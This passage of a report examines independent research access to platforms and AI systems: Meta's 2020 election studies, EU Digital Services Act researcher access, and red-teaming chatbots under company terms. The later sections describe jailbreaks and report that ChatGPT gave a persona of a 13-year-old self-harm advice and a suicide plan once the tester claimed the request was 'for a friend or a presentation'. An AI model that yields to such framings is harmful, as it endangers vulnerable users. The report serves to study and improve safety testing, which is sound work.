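Meta blurred this distinction in its public account. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*). The word "alone" made the claim easy to defend, since few serious critics think social media is the only cause. Clegg also wrote that there was little evidence of meaningful effects on political attitudes, which is a broader claim than three months of data can support. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker protested.

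### Wagner's assessment

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's observer and was not paid by Meta. He sat in on 350 online meetings, read drafts and internal documents, and conducted 41 interviews. In a *Science* article published with the first papers, he called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". But he argued that the partnership should not be a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

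Wagner explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. One was that Meta had limited the questions the academics could study. They could switch off existing features or rearrange the feed. Some also wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation, but Meta refused. A study of whether Facebook could be better for democracy might well have produced a less comfortable answer for Meta than a study of whether turning off the algorithm helped.

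The academics also depended on Meta's researchers to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that these researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

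Several of the academics, as well as Wagner, told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Wagner also found the company's researchers eager to help with methods. But people can only request data they know about, so the academics and Wagner could still have missed something important.

Wagner was also concerned about the order of publication. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, which the academics agreed to. Meta's researchers had told Wagner that they expected these experiments to show the smallest effects, and the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The order also had innocent explanations. Experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several sources of data, and editors at leading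 journals like them. Under the project's rules, Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.

Even so, the order of publication mattered because the remaining papers took so long to appear. Iyer counted six published papers as of May 2025. A reader who formed an opinion in 2023 had seen less than a quarter of the planned research, and that portion had been chosen partly on Meta's advice. Not all the later results were unfavourable to Meta. Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the election and found no measurable effect on their attitudes, knowledge or behaviour.

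Wagner also doubted that researchers elsewhere could copy the arrangement. Refusing Meta's money protected the American academics' independence, but they had other funds to pay for research assistants and a public relations firm. Many experts at poorer universities lack such funds, so a partnership that relied on unpaid outsiders would tend to exclude them.

### The algorithm changed during the experiment

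Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election. These "break-glass" measures, meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud, changed the usual algorithm while Guess and colleagues were comparing it with a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes in their paper.

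This matters most for misinformation. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. If Meta had temporarily made the algorithm stricter, the experiment would have overstated how much Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi and colleagues used Facebook's data on shared links, which had once left out half of US users. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. They had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but the company did not review their work.

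A rough calculation shows how much this could change the result. It assumes that the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed. If the measures had been in force throughout the experiment, the algorithm's advantage without them would have been about 22% instead of 41%. If they began on election day, 3 November, they covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the advantage without them would have been about 32%. In both cases, the normal algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

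These figures are only a guide. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with at least two reports for misinformation. The amount of election misinformation may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Meta has never published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes, so outsiders cannot properly correct the figures.

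Guess and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection in their paper, where they warned that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That warning is a fair defence of the experiment as a comparison between two feeds in late 2020. It describes the comparison less well, because readers would not learn from it that one of the feeds had changed partway through.

Despite the dispute, the main finding on attitudes still holds for the period of the study. People with a chronological feed did not become measurably less polarised than people with the algorithm Meta was then using. That finding is harder to extend to the normal algorithm. If the normal version polarises people by showing them more misinformation, the emergency measures could have hidden some of the harm. This problem probably affects the other two experiments less, because both groups in each had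 an algorithmic feed and the measures would have affected both.

Nothing in the critique suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims of fraud. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching, and that registering a study in advance does not prevent this. The academics had to declare their methods before they started, but Meta did not have to declare changes to the feed. Editorial control, which is also important to evaluators working inside AI laboratories, therefore gave the academics less protection than it seemed to, because Meta still controlled which experiments they could run, what data they could see and how the feed worked during the study.

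Kevin Munger, a political scientist, is more pessimistic. According to a summary of Munger's argument in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such experiments, so even very precise results may not apply a few years later. Munger wants regulators to make the companies measure and disclose their own effects. That would produce more evidence, but the companies would control the measurements unless outsiders could check them.

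Some experiments can be run without the company's help. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) describes a study that researchers deliberately ran without X's involvement. They suspected that the Meta experiments had found no effect because an algorithm has a lasting effect when people first use it, which switching it off later does not undo. X's users and algorithm differ from Facebook's, so the study cannot show that this happened in 2020. Nyhan and colleagues looked for a difference between newer and longer-term Facebook users and found none, but their experiment reduced like-minded content and left the algorithm running.

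## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

The academics in the 2020 election project could study only what Meta agreed to. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, now requires the largest platforms to give data to researchers who meet certain conditions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that refuses. The law firm Hogan Lovells contrasts this with the earlier system, in which platforms worked with researchers voluntarily and "on mutually beneficial terms".

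Researchers could first apply for platforms' non-public data in late October 2025, but regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026. The delay came from the regulators' vetting, since no request had reached the stage where a platform could object. Researchers have had more success getting public data, but platforms still decide who qualifies for it.

### Which companies and which data

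Article 40 covers "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines", which the Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. There were about 25 in September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. The designated services include social networks, online shops and pornography sites. The law does not cover e-rater or the Epic Sepsis Model, because neither is an online platform.

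Designation brings many other duties, so some companies contest it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that Amazon and Zalando, a German fashion retailer, both lost challenges in the EU's General Court and have appealed.

Researchers can use the right only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures a platform takes against them. The DSA's broad list of these risks covers illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, and harm to elections, public debate and public security. It also covers gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

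Article 40 sets different rules for public and non-public data. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can reach through the platform's website or app, such as public posts. Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see, and a regulator must approve, or "vet", the researcher who wants it.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at research organisations |
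| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |
| Duty to publish results | None | Yes, free of charge |

Paragraph 4 could give vetted researchers data that no scraper can collect. They could, for example, ask for European records of the ads that Facebook stopped before they ran, which Le Pochat and colleagues could not see. The DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report* describes similar plans among academics who were preparing applications. Some wanted to study shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly makes a user's posts harder to find, and others wanted to study undisclosed political influence campaigns.

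### How a vetted request works

The DSA left the Commission to write the detailed rules on how researchers get access to non-public data, in what is called a delegated act. The Commission adopted these rules on 2 July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October.

A researcher starts by working out what data a company has. Each platform should publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can ask for data it leaves out, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre.

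The researcher then applies through an online portal. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the regulator that matters most is Ireland's media commission, Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who is funding the research;
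- be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that they need the data, for the period requested, and that the request is proportionate;
- use the data to study systemic risks or the measures against them;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform is based. If they apply in their own country, that coordinator makes only an initial assessment, and the one in the platform's country makes the decision. The decision is due within 80 working days of the application.

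If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" specifying the data and the conditions of access. The platform may have to transfer the data, or it may keep them in a secure environment where the researcher can analyse but not copy them. Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as amended for the DSA, a platform "shall provide access" once the Irish regulator issues a reasoned request.

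The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. Article 40 lets it do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to provide the data. The coordinator decides whether to change the request. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial concerns should not automatically lead to a refusal, but may justify stricter security.

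A platform that still objects can ask for mediation. The coordinator does not have to take part or accept the outcome, and it can end the talks if they take too long. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that a platform may also be able to appeal against the whole request in the Irish courts.

The platform should deliver the data with documentation such as codebooks and changelogs, and should not restrict the researcher's software or methods of analysis. The rules on methods are much better than the terms Shermis accepted from essay-scoring vendors. Changelogs might help with the problem Bagchi and colleagues found in the 2020 experiments, though a log of changes to a data set may not record changes to the algorithm behind it.

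The portal publishes an overview of every reasoned request, including any amendments. These overviews would provide an advance public list of studies and show whether a platform had narrowed the original request. They cover only approved requests, so they would not show which questions the regulators had turned down.

### A refused request for TikTok's data

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data filed on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team, made up of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok after hidden influencer marketing and live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team asked for public posts that were hard to collect through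 TikTok's research tools, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

The team applied through the Dutch coordinator. The Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved its status, had not shown that it was independent of commercial interests, had not met the security requirements, had not justified the data and period it requested, and had not adequately explained how it would publish results while protecting personal data. The other two conditions concerned funding and the purpose of the research, so the Irish coordinator apparently accepted paid political content on TikTok as a suitable subject.

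Some of these failures had little to do with the quality of the research. All three applicants worked full time at universities, but their proof of this was not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish regulator accepts. They had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because they had applied in the Netherlands, but learned that Irish law governed the whole procedure.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before the regulators published much of their guidance, and treated the application like a research grant application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so less experienced applicants would probably have found it at least as hard.

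Strict vetting has a good justification. Kogan, who passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, was an academic too, and the data available under paragraph 4 can be far more sensitive than what his app collected. But the resources needed for a successful application will tend to exclude researchers without the support of a large university. Wagner feared that unpaid partnerships like Meta's would have the same effect. A researcher comparing several platforms must also file a separate application for each one.

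A researcher who is refused access can ask the Irish regulator for a review, but has only 14 days to do so under the *Broadcasting Act 2009*. A team that needs lawyers at two universities to agree on its arguments could easily miss that deadline.

### No approvals by mid-September 2026

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and common subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. On 20 May, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, but that the process was improving and regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

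Four months later, Weller told the conference in Hamburg that coordinators had still not approved any application. By then the 80-working-day limit had passed for all 49 applications counted in May. Coordinators can extend the limit if they give reasons, so the delay does not necessarily mean they broke the rules. Weller also said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

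Weller's account conflicts with *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), which said in early September that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch wanted to know whether the summaries were drawing readers away from news sites. It may have applied but not yet received data, which would make the two accounts compatible.

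The number of applications is also small. In spring 2025, 116 researchers took part in Coimisiún na Meán's survey about access. Some researchers may be waiting to see whether anyone succeeds. Others may still be learning how the system works, since Slovenia's regulator planned an introductory event for researchers as late as 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, in *AKOS*).

More staff would help, particularly in Ireland. Other countries' coordinators can share the work by assessing applications before they reach Dublin, but their capacity is also limited. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported in August that the German government planned no new posts for supervising platforms, although the regulator's duties had grown.

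The vetted route had therefore produced no published evidence by mid-September, the same result as if every platform had refused access. But regulators can remove its present obstacles by issuing clearer guidance, adding staff or letting applicants correct their paperwork.

### Public data and the fine against X

The right to public data is older and has applied to the first designated platforms since 2023. Researchers apply directly to the platform, so the process is much like the old system of permission, except that the platform must follow the law when it decides.

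The early results were uneven. The Commission asked 17 platforms how they were complying, according to the think tank interface. *From Policy to Practice*, by Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, describes the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, which has monitored how access works since early 2024 and runs a tracker where researchers report the outcomes of their requests. By March 2026, X had rejected about three-quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok had approved about three-quarters, according to *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by two of the project's staff.

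If the shares come from researchers' own reports, they may be skewed, because researchers with a grievance are probably more likely to report it. The staff also found more direct evidence of obstruction. Some platforms asked for information that the law does not require or rejected applications on grounds that it does not allow.

A platform with a high approval rate can still provide poor data. The staff reported that researchers had repeatedly found official data sets and tools to be incomplete and unreliable, sometimes by comparing them with data they had scraped. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research tool as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". The tracker would count a researcher who received half the relevant posts from TikTok as a success, but that researcher might do worse research than one who scraped the posts after X denied them access.

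The Commission enforces this part of the law against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It has taken action against four companies over public data:

| Company | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | June 2025 | Binding commitments to address the Commission's concerns |
| Meta | October 2025 | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| TikTok | October 2025 | Preliminary finding of a breach |
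| X | December 2025 | Final decision and fine, after a preliminary finding in July 2024 |

The Commission's €120 million fine against X was the first under the DSA. The decision also covered X's paid blue check marks and its advertising archive, so only part of the sum concerned researchers. One of the Commission's objections was that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping public posts. This is a change from the disputes over the NYU Ad Observatory and AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project, in which Facebook used its terms to stop the research. A preliminary finding carries much less weight than a final decision because the company can still answer the evidence against it.

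The Commission's power is of limited use to a researcher with a deadline. The Commission looks for signs that a platform is systematically breaking the law and does not rule on individual refusals. It fined X 17 months after its preliminary finding against the company, but a researcher who wants to monitor an election needs the data within weeks.

Some researchers have therefore gone to court. In February 2025, a Berlin court issued an urgent order requiring X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data before Germany's federal election later that month. X contested the order. Urgent proceedings can be fast enough for an election, but they do not settle what the law means. In an October 2026 update to his summary, Peers wrote that the case law had not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA against large platforms in court. If they can't, researchers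 will depend on the Commission's priorities, and a platform that refuses one inconvenient researcher while treating most others well may face no penalty.

### What the platforms still control

Even after a regulator approves a request, the platform will be able to influence the evidence in several ways, perhaps most importantly by controlling how the data are described. Weller called the platforms' data catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers may ask for data that a catalogue does not mention, but they must explain why they need the data, which is hard without knowing what exists. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had the same problem, though they could at least ask Meta's researchers.

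The law does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Such totals could show how often TikTok removed political posts, but not what the posts said or why moderators objected to them. The text of the posts would let a researcher judge whether the removals were right, but would also raise harder privacy questions.

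The platform also prepares the data it delivers. A regulator can order it to hand over a complete data set, but may be unable to tell whether it has done so. Giglietto found the gap in Facebook's link data only by comparing the data with other figures. European researchers could make similar checks using scraped posts or data from volunteers' browsers. The new right therefore works better if researchers also keep these older methods, particularly because a platform has more reason to be careful when it knows they can check.

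A platform can also influence when researchers receive data, because requests for changes, mediation and an appeal could all delay delivery even if the platform eventually loses. The delay would do little harm to a study of long-term trends but could ruin one about an election or a feature that the platform is about to replace.

Platforms can also object to requests for access. They have good reason to protect details that would help spammers evade their filters, but the term "trade secret" could cover much of how a ranking algorithm works. Companies could previously refuse access outright, but the law now requires them to suggest an alternative and lets the regulator decide. The effect will depend on how often regulators accept these alternatives, and they had not had to consider any by mid-September 2026.

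Researchers may also have to sign agreements with the platform before they see the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect these to involve the company's terms of service and confidentiality agreements. A confidentiality clause could protect users, but a broad one could reintroduce the kind of publication review that Perelman refused. The researcher's duty to publish, a condition of access, would be a strong argument against a broad clause.

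Article 40 also gives researchers data without letting them run experiments. They cannot require Meta to run an experiment like the academics' 2020 study, which showed some users a chronological feed and compared the results. But platforms constantly run their own tests, giving some users a new feature and comparing them with the rest. Weller said researchers had asked for data on these tests during the discussions about the rules. Such data could be good evidence of cause and effect, but only on questions the company had chosen to test.

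### ChatGPT and the right to test a model

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). After that, researchers will be able to request its data under Article 40.

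It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission treats it as a search engine because it can search the web, and OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of that function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users and that it can answer many questions without searching. They suggest that the ordinary chat function could still count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, a researcher might be able to request data about an answer that cited a newspaper, but not about one the model produced from its training alone.

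The right to public data will probably matter less for a chatbot than for a social network. A post on X may be visible to everyone, but ChatGPT normally answers one person in a private conversation. Most of the useful records would therefore be non-public, and researchers would need to be vetted to access them.

Those records could be very valuable. Someone studying an election could ask which news sources ChatGPT had cited when people asked about the candidates. Testers with ordinary accounts can see how ChatGPT answers their own questions, but not what millions of voters asked or what it told them. The scores that Epic's model had given real patients were useful to the Michigan researchers for the same reason. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, so even an anonymised set of conversations could reveal who some of those people are. A regulator would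 have good reason to require a secure environment or limit the request to totals.

Article 40 gives researchers a right to such records, but it does not entitle them to test the model by sending ChatGPT thousands of prompts, switching off its safety filters, fine-tuning it or inspecting its weights. The law does not define "data", so a researcher could argue that the weights are data too. OpenAI would have an unusually strong objection, because a leak would compromise its security and expose its most valuable trade secret, and the researcher would have to show that a narrower request would not be enough. A request for the results of OpenAI's own tests seems more likely to succeed, although OpenAI would have chosen the methods.

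The lack of testing rights matters most for dangers that rarely appear in ordinary use. Records of past conversations might show how ChatGPT usually responds to teenagers who mention self-harm, but they would not reliably show whether a determined user could get help with a weapon, because few users try and those who do may not have found a method that works.

Article 40 also applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and developers can release a new model without first giving researchers any data about it. Regulators have broader powers than researchers. Designated companies must explain their algorithms to regulators, and the EU's separate AI Act provides for official evaluations of some models. Researchers must still query ChatGPT directly as customers, under OpenAI's terms of service.

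## Testing public chatbots under the developer's terms of service

Anyone with an ordinary account can test how a chatbot answers. The tester can ask the same question in twenty languages, pose as a worried parent, or try a jailbreak, which is a prompt or trick that bypasses a model's safeguards. Outsiders have found serious flaws this way. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, list weaknesses in less common languages and a wide range of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Universal jailbreaks work on many kinds of harmful request.

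But the developer can close the account, and because a chatbot's answers are private, there is usually nothing to study without one.

### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which X had sued over its reports, tested ChatGPT in 2025 using accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds (*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, 2025). Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers gave ChatGPT 20 prompts as each persona, in a conversation of up to two hours. They then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API, its interface for other software, and collected 1,200 responses.

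The researchers judged 638 of the responses (53%) harmful. The share was 66% for eating disorders, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report, and so just under half for the other two subjects combined. In the original conversations, ChatGPT gave Bridget advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote a suicide plan within 65 minutes. The researchers could easily get round its refusals by saying that the answer was for a friend or a presentation. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour before giving detailed plans for it (PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025)).

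The conversations are good evidence that ChatGPT would give dangerous advice to someone posing as a vulnerable 13-year-old. The 53% figure does not show how often real teenagers get bad advice, because CCDH chose prompts about severe harms and decided for itself which answers were harmful.

The 1,200 responses are also not 1,200 independent tests, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

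effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same verdict). If ρ were 0, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If ρ were 0.5, the effective sample would be 114 and the margin about 9 points. In the worst case, with ρ at 1, CCDH's effective sample would be only 60 and the margin about 13 points. Even at the low end of that margin, about 40% of answers to prompts like these would be harmful.

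### Why the API and the app can differ

CCDH saw harmful answers in the ChatGPT app but measured the 53% rate through the API. The app and the API can respond differently even when they use the same model. OpenAI writes the app's system prompt, while API customers usually write their own. The app may also draw on earlier conversations or run extra filters. An API request normally contains only what the tester puts in it, so the model gets no information that a user is 13 unless the tester includes it.

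These differences could make the API figure too high or too low. Extra filters in the app would block some of the harmful answers that the API let through. But a long conversation can make a model more likely to give harmful answers, in which case separate API requests would understate the problem. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a closed system withholds an answer, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined or the user interface cut off the reply.

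OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the consumer product, forbid users to extract output automatically. This makes it hard to run all 1,200 tests in the app, which would be the obvious check. The API has separate business terms, so OpenAI's rules encourage testers to run large tests through the API, even if they want to know about the app.

By August 2026 OpenAI's flagship model was GPT-5.6 Sol, so repeating CCDH's test on the current product would examine a different model. If the new test found fewer harmful answers, OpenAI might have fixed the problem, or CCDH might have overstated it. Researchers would need the old model to find out which, and a developer can withdraw a model at any time.

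### Bans, suspensions and lawsuits

A tester who copied CCDH's method in late 2026 would probably break OpenAI's rules. The terms require accurate registration details, which rules out registering as an invented teenager. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. OpenAI does not explain where the line falls. Presumably a tester may give a model a thousand maths problems but not a thousand questions about self-harm. OpenAI may grant exceptions to partners case by case.

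Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaks "without prior authorization from Anthropic" and forbids a banned user from returning through another account. The company may restrict or close an account if it merely suspects a violation.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they did describe how Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after Southen showed that its image generator had what Southen and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney did not refund suspended subscriptions, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

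Nobody has published a count of how often developers ban researchers' accounts for testing chatbots. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but most of those users were presumably not testing its models.

Lawsuits are a more remote risk. *Sandvig* dealt only with criminal charges under the CFAA, but companies can also bring civil claims under that law. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT had amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company rather than suing an academic, but a university's lawyers might still take note.

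The rules also affect which systems researchers study. Longpre and colleagues found that safety research concentrated on OpenAI's models, whose terms were often loosely enforced, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and run without an account. Some researchers also avoided the most dangerous subjects. These impressions came from informal conversations among people who had done safety research, so they leave out anyone the rules had deterred entirely. As with e-rater, published criticism may focus on the systems that are easiest to test.

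### Seven companies' policies

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies for OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2, Inflection-1, Meta's Llama 2, Midjourney v6 and Cohere's Command. They checked whether each company offered an API, deeper access, a programme for researchers, a "bug bounty" (payment for reporting security flaws) and legal protection. They also checked whether it explained how it enforced its rules, gave users reasons for its decisions and heard appeals.

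None of the seven companies fully protected independent research. The existing protections mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account, and left out tests of whether a model would produce hate speech or help with a weapon. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their terms, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

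The comparison covers written policies, which are an imperfect guide to how companies behave. Midjourney, for example, offered appeals but suspended more researchers than any other company that Longpre and colleagues knew of.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise good-faith researchers two kinds of protection, which they called safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it also makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. A legal safe harbour alone would have protected Southen from a lawsuit, but Midjourney could still have closed the account.

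A technical safe harbour works only if the company can recognise researchers. It could let universities or nonprofits approve them in advance and trace any misuse back to the institution. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for Meta's data. This option would exclude many people if the company accepted only a few partners. The company could instead offer an independent appeal after a suspension, but the researcher would have no access until the appeal was decided.

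Developers have good reasons for restricting tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons. A company cannot easily tell whether a stranger asking for such help is a researcher. A legal safe harbour handles this problem fairly well because it covers only people who can later show that they followed the rules. A technical safe harbour is riskier because a terrorist might get the answer before anyone reviewed the account. Approving users in advance would reduce that risk. Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life science users apply for adjusted safeguards, though it decides for itself whom to accept.

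Developers also want time to fix a jailbreak before criminals learn about it. The proposed safe harbours would require researchers to report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Researchers would also have to respect other users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. A company could keep its ban on using a chatbot's answers to train a rival model, since few safety tests involve this.

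Some problems would remain. Asking a model for certain images can be illegal whatever the motive, and a company cannot waive criminal law. The company would still have to pay people to sort serious reports from trivial ones. The proposal would not help a developer that simply feared bad headlines, because it expressly forbids limiting research on the grounds that it might go against the company's interests.

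### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also sought legal protection from the US government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers had already won one. A petition asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI.

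In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the section 1201 exemption that AI researchers had sought. She acknowledged that the trustworthiness of AI mattered, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. NTIA, which had heard complaints about access to AI systems, had supported an exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024)).

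The refusal did not make AI safety research illegal. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said it was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). That offers researchers some comfort, although a court could disagree. Perlmutter's reasoning also supports the case for a technical safe harbour, because an exemption from copyright law would not have reopened anyone's account.

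### The companies' terms by late 2026

Two of the seven companies soon changed their policies. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the 2024 paper. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief based on the review, reports that Anthropic later began paying for jailbreaks in high-risk fields. It also notes that Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" of its API but made no explicit legal promise.

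By late 2026 the largest developers offered more ways to report flaws, but still no general permission to look for them:

| Company | At the time of the 2024 review | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security and some academic safety research | Bans unsolicited safety testing; pays for some safety flaws, but accepts jailbreaks only in private programmes |
| Anthropic | Security safe harbour, at its own discretion | Bans jailbreaks without permission; has a confidential programme for weapons-related jailbreaks and an open one for cyberattack jailbreaks |
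| Google | Bug bounty for security flaws | Excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme |
| Meta | Security safe harbour, at its own discretion | Excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme |

OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws in March. It covers, for example, hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a separate programme for jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information, but it selects the participants and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

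Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such confidentiality agreements can silence researchers indefinitely. Anthropic's weapons-related jailbreak programme prohibits researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks that the company has fixed, unless it consents. Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works. Once it is fixed, the agreement mainly stops buyers and regulators from learning that the flaw existed. The same kind of selective disclosure hid unfavourable drug trials.

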